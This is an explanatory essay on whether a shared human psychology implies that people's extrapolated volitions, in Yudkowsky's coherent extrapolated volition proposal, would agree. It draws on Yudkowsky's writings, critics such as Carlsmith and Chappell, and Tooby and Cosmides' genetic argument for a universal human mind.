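# Does a Shared Human Psychology Mean That Extrapolated Volitions Would Agree?

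## What extrapolated volition is and when volitions cohere

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a very capable artificial intelligence should try to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) put it forward in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He proposed that the AI work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought longer and had grown up further together, and act on those wishes where they agree strongly enough. He did not want the AI to follow a short list of moral principles written in advance, because its programmers might get them wrong.

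Nobody can carry out the extrapolation, so nobody can check directly whether the wishes would agree. One indirect reason to expect agreement is evolutionary psychology's claim that all humans share the same complex mental design. How far that claim supports expecting agreement depends on what has to agree with what, and how strongly. Yudkowsky gave fairly definite, though provisional, answers on both points.

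### Volition and decision

Fred wants a diamond, which lies in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, even though he decides to take box A. He describes in four ways what goes wrong if a helper who knows the truth hands over box A. Fred would have been happier with box B. He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen it. He wanted the box with the diamond and named box A only because of his guess. And he would have chosen box B had he known where the diamond was. These are different tests, and though they all favor box B here, they could yield different results in a harder case.

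In the diamond example, the new information changes Fred's choice of means but not his end. An ultimate end is something a person wants for its own sake. The box is not one, but the diamond might be, unless Fred plans to sell it. The distinction matters when two friends disagree about which box to open, because looking inside settles the disagreement if both only want the diamond found, but not if each wants to own it.

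Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what Fred's volition is about an AI's code. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and different possible future Freds would write different code. But some wishes about unfamiliar things need very little extrapolation. Even today's Fred, who does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, would not want anyone to build a machine that fills the solar system with paperclips.

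### The conditions of extrapolation

Yudkowsky uses the term "dynamic" for the procedure that takes a model of someone's mind and the relevant facts, and produces an account of that person's volition. The 2004 paper sets four main conditions on it.

The first is that people *knew more*, and it covers the diamond: correct Fred's belief about the boxes and his choice changes.

*Thought faster* covers cases where someone has the facts right but reasons poorly. For example, a person plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see, and prefer, a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase for thinking smarter, with more computing power or more neurons, and accepts that the present person may then find it harder to recognise the result as their own.

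The condition *were more the people we wished we were* differs because it changes desires as well as beliefs. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts other people. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, that he hopes to outgrow hatred, and that this hope would deepen over the years. When the AI reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, the modelled Fred rejects the plan and is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. He distinguishes the "human", what people are, from the "humane", what they, being human, wish they were. But the correction comes entirely from Fred's own attitudes. If Fred prized his hatred, and would still prize it after any amount of thought, the same procedure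 would leave him wanting Steve dead. Yudkowsky concedes that an unkind majority of 80% is a real possibility.

The last condition is that people *had grown up farther together*. A model of humankind should include how people change one another, rather than predict who each of us would become by deciding everything alone in a padded cell, because some of the forces that make people kinder are social. The dynamic may leave out social influences that people would not want it to follow; Yudkowsky's example is the search for the most appealing trash television. Unlike the other three conditions, this one could itself produce agreement, because people who argue and live together for long enough may come to share wishes that none of them started with.

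Two further clauses make the procedure itself depend on what people want. The AI should count only the desires that a person would want it to count, so it checks whether Fred wants a given desire included before it works out what he wants. And if people's extrapolated wishes favour a different procedure, or none, the original procedure should rewrite or replace itself.

### Spread, muddle and distance

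Not every extrapolation gives a usable answer. Yudkowsky named three measures of how usable an answer is, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace with something more principled.

*Spread* is unpredictability in where a person's extrapolation ends up. If the best forecast is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, there is spread in your volition about the banana, whether the cause is quantum randomness, missing information or a calculation too long to finish. The wish to be a better person can increase or decrease spread. If someone is torn over what kind of person to become, that uncertainty makes many of their later decisions harder to predict. But someone who cannot choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, as a nicer person, predictably move to Australia.

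*Muddle* is self-contradiction within one person's wishes. For example, you are muddled if you wouldn't want the banana once you got it but would complain if you didn't get it. Fred is muddled about the diamond if he refuses to consider that it might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if it is, and is still indignant when he finds box A empty.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated volition to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, the person would readily agree. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before they agreed, but the conclusion would then seem obvious. The finding that Fred does not really want Steve dead is an example. At long distance, the volition would make no sense to the present person. Yudkowsky advises people who help one another in everyday life to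 stop at short distance, because people guess unreliably about what others would want and are strongly tempted to meddle.

### What makes volitions cohere

Coherence is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions on a matter where those volitions have little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement opposes them. Coherence increases as more people actively agree, and as they back their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people actively disagree, but by less if their volitions are muddled.

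A majority is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. In Yudkowsky's example, 60% of humanity want something slightly and in a muddled way, and the 10% who strongly and clearly want the opposite might be enough to cancel it out. He gives no formula for weighing the number of people against how strong and how muddled their preferences are. On the crudest reading, which adds up weights person by person, the 10% balance the 60% once each of them counts six times as much. He also holds that countering coherence should be easier than creating it, which suggests that a lower ratio might be enough.

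Whether people's volitions cohere depends as much on what they wish for as on how strongly they wish it. Yudkowsky gives the examples of hatred between Israelis and Palestinians, Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and India and Pakistan. Each side wants something the other wants to stop, so their wishes cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, and wishes of that kind reinforce each other. Two people who hate each other may have very similar minds, but that similarity doesn't help their wishes cohere.

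Coherence is easy to confuse with convergence. Convergence is a process, in which people's wishes become more alike as the extrapolation proceeds. Coherence is the agreement that exists at whatever point the AI takes stock. Wishes can converge for a long time and still end too far apart to act on, and they can cohere with no convergence at all if people agreed from the start, as they presumably do about the paperclips. (The 2004 paper has a slightly different use for "converges". There it concerns whether humankind's future course is predictable. Where the course hangs on decisions that people have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait.)

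### Preventing and steering

Yudkowsky asks for less agreement when the AI would prevent a specific outcome than when it would bring one about. Ruling out a narrow set of futures leaves nearly all the others available, so people who want very different things can all support it, whereas steering humanity into a narrow set gives up nearly all the others, including most of what those people wanted.

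Spread, muddle and distance weaken the case for action more than they weaken the case for restraint. Suppose our unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

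An AI that attempts less can use a coarser extrapolation. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want only a limited set of emergency measures from it and would rather settle the rest of their future themselves. For that purpose, it might be enough for the AI to be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of the population agreeing on some proposition. It would not have to predict any one person accurately.

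### When nothing coherent turns up

If the extrapolation finds no agreement worth acting on, Yudkowsky does not allow the AI to guess. It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt "must fail visibly and safely". He says the procedure does not force people's volitions to agree, and that "humanity didn't want anything coherent" is a possible finding.

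He does allow the programmers to test more than one plausible definition of what humanity "wants" and look for one that yields a coherent answer, provided that the search is small, stops at the first adequate result, and selects only for coherence, and that someone checks whether the answer makes sense. In his sketch, the programmers vary only how far to extrapolate and which of two orders to work in. This weakens the test a little, because each extra definition is another chance to find agreement that depends on the definition. A coherent answer on the second or third attempt is therefore worse evidence of a common human will than the same answer on the first.

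### Later revisions

In the paper itself, Yudkowsky calls the essay "already obsolete" two days after writing it. He had confused a first procedure for asking what people want with a description of a world that would be pleasant to live in. He now thought the rules tying the AI's influence to the degree of coherence belonged mainly to the description. As part of the procedure, they could require an unrealistic unanimity before anyone could improve on the programmers' starting point, and he wanted a sufficiently strong win to be able to rewrite the procedure outright. The rules on preventing and steering are therefore best read as his guess about a good arrangement, though he kept the idea of acting on extrapolated wishes where they agree.

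He later corrected a common misreading of the name. In a remark included in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, he explains that "coherent" marks the parts of an extrapolated volition on which the AI should act, and does not imply that an extrapolated volition must be coherent. Where extrapolation could lead to several outcomes, the AI should keep acceptable paths open and not pick one itself. The entry adds that people often use "CEV" loosely for the idealised wishes of a single person, in which case the question of agreement between people does not arise.

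Around 2016 Yudkowsky restated the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the technical explainer site Arbital. Extrapolated volition there is what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control. The list no longer includes growing up together. The AI then does what people would want "to whatever extent" most of those now living would predictably want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want not to become paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings after any amount of reflection. The AI should then prevent people from becoming paperclips and leave their choice of toppings alone. The response to failure also changes somewhat. If wishes don't cohere on some matters, the AI ignores those matters. If they seem to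 cohere on nothing, Yudkowsky now suspects a problem with the definition of volition before he suspects one with humanity, though he warns that a project that needed a dozen definitions would probably end up with the first one whose flaws were hidden. He also says that CEV is far too difficult a goal for anyone's first attempt at a very capable AI.

Strength of feeling still counts in this version. A small group that strongly objects to cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it, since most people would gain little from the cruelty. But a note that Yudkowsky added in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg, shows how badly such weighting can go wrong. One way to weigh strong minority wishes is to imagine delegates who bargain knowing that a random delegate will become dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100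 times as bad as the good future is good. For the other 99%, failed talks are then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to hand over every resource in return for a promise of no hell. Yudkowsky accepts this as sufficient reason to reject a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining.

Arbital's entry also does not assume that people are fundamentally alike. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that every human embodies the same implicit moral questions, so two people may reasonably expect their extrapolated volitions to disagree about some things.

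## The argument from shared minds to shared values

Psychological unity is the claim that all humans, apart from damage and some sex differences, share the same complex mental adaptations, which are evolved traits that work only when many genes act together. If this is true, it seems natural to expect extrapolated volitions to agree, since every extrapolation would start from the same kind of mind. But neither the 2004 paper nor Yudkowsky's 2008 blog posts contain a complete argument from shared minds to shared values. The parts are scattered, and he wrote several of them for other purposes.

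### Shared psychology in the 2004 paper

The phrase "shared emotional psychology" comes from Yudkowsky's argument against giving an AI a short list of moral rules. He represents human wants as a sum of components, U₁ through U₂₄₅, which stand for the hundreds of drives in human psychology. A programmer who turns ten of them into commandments gives the AI at best a rough copy of those ten, and the AI then acts with no regard for the other 235. For example, it might keep people from harm by taking away their liberty. Programmers overlook this because they imagine giving their rules to an attentive human student, who already cares about liberty and fairness and interprets each rule accordingly.

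The argument requires only that people resemble one another far more than they resemble an AI built from scratch. It doesn't require them to agree, since a student can understand a commandment perfectly and still reject it.

Yudkowsky returns to shared psychology when he considers whether most people are simply nasty. Extrapolation can leave out a person's nastiness only if that person wishes to be better. He thinks it unlikely that most people lack this wish, because it "looks culturally universal", but he calls his own intuition "worthless reasoning". It might mislead him because the people whose words reach the history books are not typical. If only 20% of people cared about being nice, they might still account for all the famous cases of niceness, because everyone likes to pass those stories on. The wish to be better could therefore appear in every culture even if most people lacked it.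 Yudkowsky imagines the other 80% voting for a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, since the 80% would lose nothing by it.

His fallback plans for that case would be unnecessary if a shared mental design guaranteed similar wishes. The programmers might instead extrapolate an idealised generic human, perhaps with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of genetically diverse people who are all in the top bracket for niceness.

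He does not mention genetics when he directly answers why volitions would cohere. He says that benevolent wishes reinforce one another, and he lists four causes of disagreement that the conditions of extrapolation should weaken: wrong guesses about facts, poor solutions to problems, impulses people wish were weaker, and decisions they would not want counted.

The idea that disagreement often comes from factual error is older than CEV. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined a planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer traffic accidents because both value human life. The Dexters believe that driving on the right minimises accidents, and the Sinisters believe that driving on the left does, so a test could settle the matter. But he admitted that he invented the case because he couldn't think of any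 interesting issue that people had argued entirely as a question of fact. Even the inhabitants of his planet would call it a moral issue and choose sides partly out of loyalty to their faction.

A list of removable causes of disagreement supports coherence only if there are few other causes. Two people who have corrected all their errors might still value different things as ends in themselves. Psychological unity could be a reason to think such differences are rare, but the 2004 paper does not use it that way. Yudkowsky even calls it "quite unlikely" that there is a grand unifying theory of what to care about that is the same for everyone.

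### The genetic argument and a denial

The genetic argument comes from Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). If gene B is useful only in combination with gene A, selection strongly favours B only after nearly everyone carries A. Complex traits therefore evolve gene by gene, with each gene spreading after the ones it depends on are nearly universal, and the whole species ends up with the finished trait. One bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Yudkowsky applies this to the brain, citing as evidence that people in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. He makes an exception only for differences between men and women, whom selection has pushed in opposite directions.

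Yudkowsky concludes that other minds could be very different from human ones. Screenwriters often depict an AI that stays calm until enough stress makes it angry, and then give it the human facial expression for anger. He objects that anger is part of how human minds are built, and that another kind of intelligence need not have it. His example of a truly alien intelligence is natural selection, which designs complex things without feeling anything. He thinks humans are "very nearly clones" by comparison.

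The commenter Z. M. Davis guessed that the post was meant to prepare for a later argument that morality is more or less objective for humans. Davis thought such an argument would fail because humans may differ enormously by human standards even if they are almost identical compared with all possible minds. Davis also argued that what everyone shares cannot settle a moral dispute, since no human could hold a view that was really contrary to human nature. Yudkowsky replied only that this was "not what this is a dependency for". A later commenter still considered psychological unity part of the CEV idea, because it suggests that people have many desires in common.

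The denial is good evidence that he did not write the post to prove that people's values agree. But later in 2008 he relied on psychological unity to defend his account of moral disagreement.

### Bob and Sally

Yudkowsky's account of morality makes it hard to explain how two people can have a moral disagreement. He later wrote on Arbital that what is "right", when a given person uses the word, depends on that person's own extrapolated volition. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected with an example in which Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. Bob and Sally plainly disagree, but if each is talking about the norms of their own morality, both statements could be true and they wouldn't contradict each other.

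Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and could be wrong about it.

He first explains how Bob could be wrong about his own morality. Bob's morality is not a list of his current opinions. It is more like a short program whose output nobody can foresee by reading it. Yudkowsky's comparison is a Turing machine (a very simple idealised computer) with only six states and two symbols, which writes about 4.6 × 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops. Bob could misjudge his morality's verdict on abortion in several ways:

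- He might be wrong about the facts, for example if he thinks fetuses are aware of the outside world.
- He might have formed his idea of a person while confused about what consciousness is.
- He might have rejected his Christian upbringing as a bad influence, while it still affects how he weighs the arguments without his noticing.
- He might believe that God's word determines what is right and that the Bible forbids abortion, and add moral rules that he would drop if he understood the universe correctly.

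Only the first leaves Bob's ultimate ends unchanged. Clearing up the confusion about consciousness would change what he says he values for its own sake.

Yudkowsky writes a conversation between Bob and Sally to show that they have a common subject, though he admits that both are unrealistically sophisticated in it. When Sally asks, Bob says he thinks most humans ought to be persuadable that abortion is wrong. Sally thinks most humans would instead agree with her if they knew the facts and heard the arguments that she has, and she doesn't attribute her view to being a psychopath. Each therefore assumes that they share a moral frame of reference. Sally points out that this assumption could be false, because neither of them can inspect their own frame or work out everything it implies. Bob answers that the frames only need to match "up to the third decimal place", or closely enough in the respects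 that bear on abortion.

They agree to treat it as one question until someone proves otherwise, which means that at least one of them is mistaken. But Bob says their frames might differ in a way no argument could resolve, as if one of them were a machine that only wanted paperclips. In that case, they would both be wrong to think they disagreed.

Bob and Sally assume that they share a frame and wait for evidence against it, so their conversation does not establish that humans share one. Yudkowsky recommends this assumption as a way of treating opponents, because he thinks telling another human that there is nothing to argue about is extreme. He would make the same assumption even about a psychopath who, if fully informed, would take a pill to become able to care about others. This may be a good rule for conducting arguments, but it is not evidence of what an AI would find if it extrapolated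 Bob's and Sally's volitions separately.

In the comments, he came closer to making an argument. When a reader asked what data had made him so confident in psychological unity, he answered, "I don't claim to be sure at all", but he offered several considerations. He said that people don't systematically separate disputes about ends from disputes about means, that they demonise their enemies, that they underestimate how far morality may still change, and that few of them understand why evolution had to make human brains alike. If humans did fall into groups with distinct values, he would expect the groups to follow sex, age and types of brain damage, not "Muslims vs. Christians!" Sex and brain damage are also the exceptions that the genetic argument allows, so here he does move from shared biology to shared values.

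He restricted this to values that people would enforce on others. He himself would not enforce a taste for pepperoni pizza or a view about sexual orientation.

### Why CEV does not depend on the argument

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky gave a reason for CEV that doesn't assume people will agree. In his view, if most humans would reject one of his value judgements even when fully informed, he may argue and fight for it himself, but he should not build an AI that enforces it on everyone.

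An example on Arbital illustrates the same distinction. One scientist believes that the electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and another believes that it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure, and a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams would satisfy neither. But both can accept an AI that works out the mass by reasoning well about the evidence. People with opposed moral views might accept CEV on similar terms, even if they expect their extrapolated volitions to differ. Agreement about the electron is likely because both scientists are asking about the same particle. Psychological unity is relevant to whether people's volitions have anything comparable in common. If they have little in common, CEV may still be a fair procedure, but the AI will seldom find anything to act on.

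### The argument in five premises

Assembled from these texts, the argument runs as follows:

1. Complex adaptations are universal in a sexually reproducing species, apart from damage and differences between the sexes.
2. The mental machinery that forms people's values consists of complex adaptations.
3. People with the same machinery have the same ultimate ends.
4. People disagree at present because of ignorance, errors of reasoning and muddle.
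5. Extrapolation removes these causes and adds no new divergence.

Therefore people's extrapolated volitions largely cohere.

The first two premises come from *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. Premise 4 generalises the case of the Dexters and Sinisters and the 2004 list of causes. Premise 5 is implicit in the hope that the extrapolation will converge. Yudkowsky comes nearest to stating premise 3 when he asks a commenter called Roko why people with the same evolved reactions would aim them at different things.

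Roko's suggested answer was that evolved feelings of disgust and approval cover only the situations our ancestors commonly met, and abortion was probably not among them. People therefore have to compare it with something else, and some see it as helping a member of the tribe while others see it as killing an infant. Yudkowsky replied by asking how much of the disagreement would last if both sides knew everything about the developing fetus. He doubted that fully informed people would still think they should enforce a view of abortion on others if no reason for directing these feelings one way or the other would persuade both sides. He added that quite a few hunter-gatherer tribes practise infanticide as birth control. His reply puts the burden of proof on those who expect a lasting difference, but it doesn't rule one out.

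Another comment on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* describes how such a difference could arise. A "something maximizer" is a machine that receives an object and then makes as many copies of it as it can. If one machine receives a paperclip and an identical one receives a pencil, they will have different ends, although neither has made a mistake. Two people could differ in the same way if experience fills in parts of a human mind in a way that the person can't later undo. The commenter granted that most people seem to have similar ends in practice, but thought that they rank them differently, for example when they must choose between an honourable death and a life in disgrace. Although the example doesn't show that human minds work like this, it shows that premise 3 needs evidence of its own, because premises 1 and 2 could both be true of a species of something maximizers.

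The phrase "the same ultimate ends" is also ambiguous. Two parents may each want their own child to win the only prize. Their ends look the same when we describe them in general terms, but their wishes conflict.

Premise 4 adds less support than it seems to. If everyone had the same ultimate ends and therefore wanted the same outcomes, any remaining disagreement would have to come from mistaken beliefs, bad reasoning or confusion. So anyone who doubts premise 3 will also doubt premise 4. People can also accept premise 4 and still disagree about who has made the errors. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky imagines unusually cautious al-Qaeda programmers building an AI. He thinks they would want to extrapolate everyone far enough for the whole world to see the light of Islam. But in his own example of Bob's errors, he expects knowledge of the universe to undo Bob's belief that God determines what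 is right. Yudkowsky and the imagined programmers both expect that removing errors would bring people to agree with them.

Premise 5 differs from premise 4 because reflection could create disagreements that people do not have now. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) compares two schools of utilitarians. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only, or mainly, about reducing suffering. The two schools often think in similar ways, belong to the same blogging communities, and mostly agree about ordinary cases. But if they followed their principles to the end, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer an empty universe. On this view, moral systems agree about familiar cases partly because people built them to fit those cases, and nothing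 similar makes them agree about more extreme ones.

Carlsmith calls the claim that reflection would make people's values robustly converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He grants that humans share bodies, genes, mental architecture and ways of learning a culture, but says nobody has yet shown that these similarities are enough. His test is more demanding than the one CEV has to meet. He asks whether one person would value a universe that another had optimised without limit, whereas an AI following CEV could leave the utilitarians' dispute alone and act only where they agree. He also expects a great many humans to do much better than a paperclip maximiser even by his test. His argument is therefore stronger against expecting people to agree on a whole future than against expecting them to agree on some emergency measures.

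### How much agreement the conclusion claims

"Shared values" can mean at least three things, and the premises support them to different degrees.

The most ambitious conclusion is that people have identical ends, meaning that after enough reflection everyone would want the same things for their own sake. Premise 3 amounts to this if we read it literally. Yudkowsky doesn't claim this. In 2004 he doubted that one theory of what to care about would suit everyone, and he later thought it unlikely that every human embodies the same moral questions.

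A more modest conclusion is that people share a frame for argument. The same facts and reasons would then move most of them in the same direction on many questions, though some disputes might never end. This is what Bob means by matching up to the third decimal place, and Yudkowsky bases his account of moral disagreement on this assumption. Volitions could then cohere on some matters and not on others, depending on whether people's remaining differences affected the answer.

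The weakest conclusion, and the one the genetic argument supports most directly, is that humans are alike only by comparison with all possible minds. Two people can be far more like each other than like a paperclip maximiser and still oppose each other on everything that humans argue about. One commenter on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* observed that a very small area in the space of minds is still not a single point, and that small differences grow when an AI acts on a large scale. If two moralities differ by an amount worth 0.0000001% of a human life per person, the difference across a billion people is one whole life.

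Even the weakest conclusion is somewhat useful for CEV, because nearly all humans would presumably object to a solar system full of paperclips, and Yudkowsky asks for less agreement when the AI would only prevent something. But it would be a mistake to show that humans are alike compared with all possible minds and then assume that they have identical ends. For example, if people in every culture feel anger, then humans differ from a machine that never does, but two angry people may still want different outcomes.

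### Rational agents and moral facts

Some philosophers expect agreement for reasons independent of human biology. Michael Smith, for instance, holds that fully rational agents would converge in what they want. Chappell defended a related view in his reply to Yudkowsky. He liked the conversation between Bob and Sally, but thought it no accident that each expects to persuade the other. In his view, the concept of morality itself involves "shared standards common to all fully reasonable agents".

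Yudkowsky's argument covers only humans. He says that a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser are not disagreeing when they act differently, and that neither has to be reasoning badly. Chappell denies that a pencil maximiser would be truly intelligent, because he thinks good reasoning involves more than updating on evidence and choosing effective means. A commenter called Carl objected that this only builds Chappell's own standards into the word "reasonable". Chappell answered that he takes reasonableness as a basic notion that he cannot define in other terms. He said that explanations have to stop somewhere and that he saw no rival theory that did better.

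Evidence also affects the two views differently. Suppose that no fact or argument could change Bob's view on abortion. Chappell can still say that Bob is mistaken, because actual humans are not fully reasonable and some may be beyond correction. But if Bob keeps his view throughout the extrapolation, that counts against coherence, whatever a fully reasonable agent would think. Studies of genes, cultures and twins can therefore support or weaken the argument from shared minds, but they hardly bear on Chappell's claim. Even if Chappell is right, CEV might fail to find agreement, because more knowledge and more time to think may not make people fully reasonable.

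The argument also differs from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Moral facts could exist without humans ever agreeing on them, and humans could agree because their minds are similar even if no moral facts existed. Yudkowsky designed CEV to work whether or not such facts exist. If some chain of moral reasoning would convince every human who heard it with an open mind, extrapolation would lead people to it even if the programmers didn't know it in advance. He planned for this possibility but didn't expect it.

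## The genetic case for a universal human mind

The belief that all people have the same kind of mind is older than modern genetics, and anthropologists call it the psychic unity of mankind. According to Lancaster University's glossary entry *Psychic unity of mankind* (2019), the German scholar Adolf Bastian (1826–1905) established the idea in anthropology, and Franz Boas adopted it in the United States and Edward Burnett Tylor in Britain. They took similarities between cultures as evidence of similar causes, but anthropologists disagreed about whether those causes were biological or whether customs had spread from place to place.

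For much of the twentieth century, social scientists combined psychic unity with a view of human nature very different from Yudkowsky's. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, reconstruct the reasoning behind that view. According to this reasoning, infants everywhere start out the same, adults differ profoundly from one society to another, and something constant cannot explain something that varies. The social scientists concluded that human nature is little more than a capacity to learn, and that culture supplies the rest. Tooby and Cosmides accept that infants everywhere are alike but reject the conclusion. They think infants share a large set of specialised mechanisms, which produce different adults because they respond to different surroundings.

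Psychic unity alone therefore implies little about people's values, because it is compatible with the view that minds start out identical and blank, and that culture can give them any values. The argument for shared values depends on a richer version of psychic unity, in which the common mind already contains machinery that shapes what people want.

### Why recombination favours a common design

The genetic argument that Yudkowsky later popularised comes from Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. Since the 1960s, biologists had found that the members of a species differ in a great many genes, so every human (identical twins aside) is genetically unique. Tooby and Cosmides wanted to explain how such people could all have the same mental design.

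Tooby and Cosmides start their answer with the way the parts of a complex system depend on one another. If a mechanic replaces one part of a car engine with a part of a radically different design, the engine will stop unless other parts change to match. A radiator hose of a different colour makes no difference. Organs are like engines in this respect, and they estimate that building one takes hundreds or thousands of genes working together.

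Sexual reproduction breaks up sets of genes, because each parent passes on a random half of what they carry. Suppose that only women had the genes for building a womb and milk glands, and only men had the genes for male organs. Their children would get part of each set and a complete version of neither. In fact, men and women carry nearly all the same genes, and a switch on the Y chromosome determines which of two developmental programmes runs. (Tooby and Cosmides identified the switch as a gene for a protein called the H-Y antigen. Later research showed that it is a different gene, SRY.)

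The same problem would arise for two rival designs of a mental mechanism. If one group of people had a hundred genes for one kind of jealousy, and another group had a hundred different genes for another kind, their descendants would inherit a mix of the two sets. A gene that needs 99 others to work is regularly useful only where almost everyone has those 99. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that complex designs must be present, at least in latent form, in every member of the species.

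Tooby and Cosmides think disease is much of the reason people differ genetically at all. A germ may go through nearly a million generations in one host's lifetime, and once it has adapted to that host's proteins, it can easily infect anyone with the same ones. Selection therefore favours children whose proteins differ from their parents' and neighbours'. Tooby and Cosmides compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, one built of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites that eat the wooden house can't eat the stone one. This kind of genetic diversity need not alter the basic design, though it will slightly affect how the design works.

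### The arithmetic of six genes

Suppose an adaptation needs n genes, and a fraction p of the population has the working version of each. If people inherit the genes independently, the chance that one person has the whole set is pⁿ. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* uses the example of six genes, each at 10%, which gives a chance of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. At 90% each, the chance is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, and at 99% each, it is about 94%.

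Natural selection depends more on how often someone who has one of the genes also has the other five, because the gene helps its carrier only when all six are present. That chance is 1 in 100,000 when each gene has a frequency of 10%, 59% at 90%, and 95% at 99%. While the genes are rare, the adaptation they could build together gives each of them almost no selective advantage.

If one person had all six genes by chance, their descendants would not keep the complete set. If each gene comes from either parent with equal probability, and the other parent is an ordinary member of a population where each gene has a frequency of 10%, the child has a 55% chance of getting each one and a 0.55⁶, or about 3%, chance of getting all six.

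Adding genes makes the requirement much stricter. If each gene is present in 99% of people, only 37% of people would have a full set of 100 genes, and only about one person in 23,000 would have a full set of 1,000. For half the population to have all 1,000, each gene would have to be present in about 99.93% of people.

The calculation assumes that everyone has one copy of each gene, but people have two. The next table shows what difference this makes with six genes.

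| Frequency of the working version | One copy per gene | Two copies, one is enough | Two copies, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in a million | about 1 in 21,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| 90% | 53% | 94% | 28% |
| 99% | 94% | 99.9% | 89% |

The numbers shift a lot, but complete sets are still very rare in the top row and common in the bottom one.

The calculation also assumes that every part is indispensable. If any five of the six genes were enough for a workable version, 89% of people would have one when each gene was at 90% frequency, and about one in 18,000 would when each was at 10%. Real adaptations can probably work with some parts missing, because they evolve from simpler versions that worked with fewer parts. That makes it easier for an adaptation to get started, but it doesn't make two rival complex designs any more likely to survive interbreeding.

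The remaining assumption, that people inherit the genes independently, is the one that matters most, because some species have evolved ways around it.

### Genes that spread before their partners

A commenter on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* objected that a gene B which depends on gene A can spread before nearly everyone has A, provided that B does no harm in people without A. If only 20% of the population has A, selection for B is a fifth as strong as it would be if everyone had A, but that may still be enough for B to spread.

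The commenter is right. Suppose B gives a 5% advantage to people who also have A. If 20% of people have A, B's average advantage is 1%. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (Kaj Sotala, 2010) repeats a rule of thumb that a beneficial gene's chance of spreading through a population is twice its advantage. A new copy of B therefore has a 2% chance of spreading, compared with 10% if everyone had A. That is low but not negligible, since the same mutation may occur many times in a large population.

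But this mostly affects the order in which the genes spread. As B becomes more common, A becomes more useful too, so both tend to spread, and nearly everyone still probably ends up with both.

The outcome differs if something keeps A at 20% permanently. B could then spread to everyone, though it would have an effect only in the fifth of the population with A. More genes could spread in the same way. Eventually almost everyone would carry the other parts of a complex adaptation that A switches on in only one person in five. So the objection leads to the kind of exception that Tooby and Cosmides already allow.

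### Switches and linked genes

Yudkowsky calls sex differences "the single allowed exception" to psychological unity, but Tooby and Cosmides allow several. They accept that a single gene can switch between two complex designs if everyone carries the genes for both, that a single gene can be an adaptation by itself in some populations, and that many genes can each adjust a shared mechanism slightly.

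In other animals, the same genes can produce very different individuals. A female ant may become a worker or a queen depending on her diet, and an alligator's sex depends on the temperature at which its egg incubates. One of Yudkowsky's commenters cited a wasp species in which some males have wings and look like females, while others are wingless and kill their rivals with huge jaws. Another replied that this is not a counterexample if every wasp has the genes for both forms and something switches between them.

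Tooby and Cosmides expect genetic switches for personality to be rare. Such a switch commits an individual at conception, before there are any cues about the world they will live in. Waiting for those cues is usually better, because the individual can then be aggressive where passive people become victims and peaceful where aggression is punished. Committing permanently at conception makes sense mainly when the body has to start specialising in the embryo, as it does for sex. This is a reason to expect few inherited types of mind, but it doesn't rule them out.

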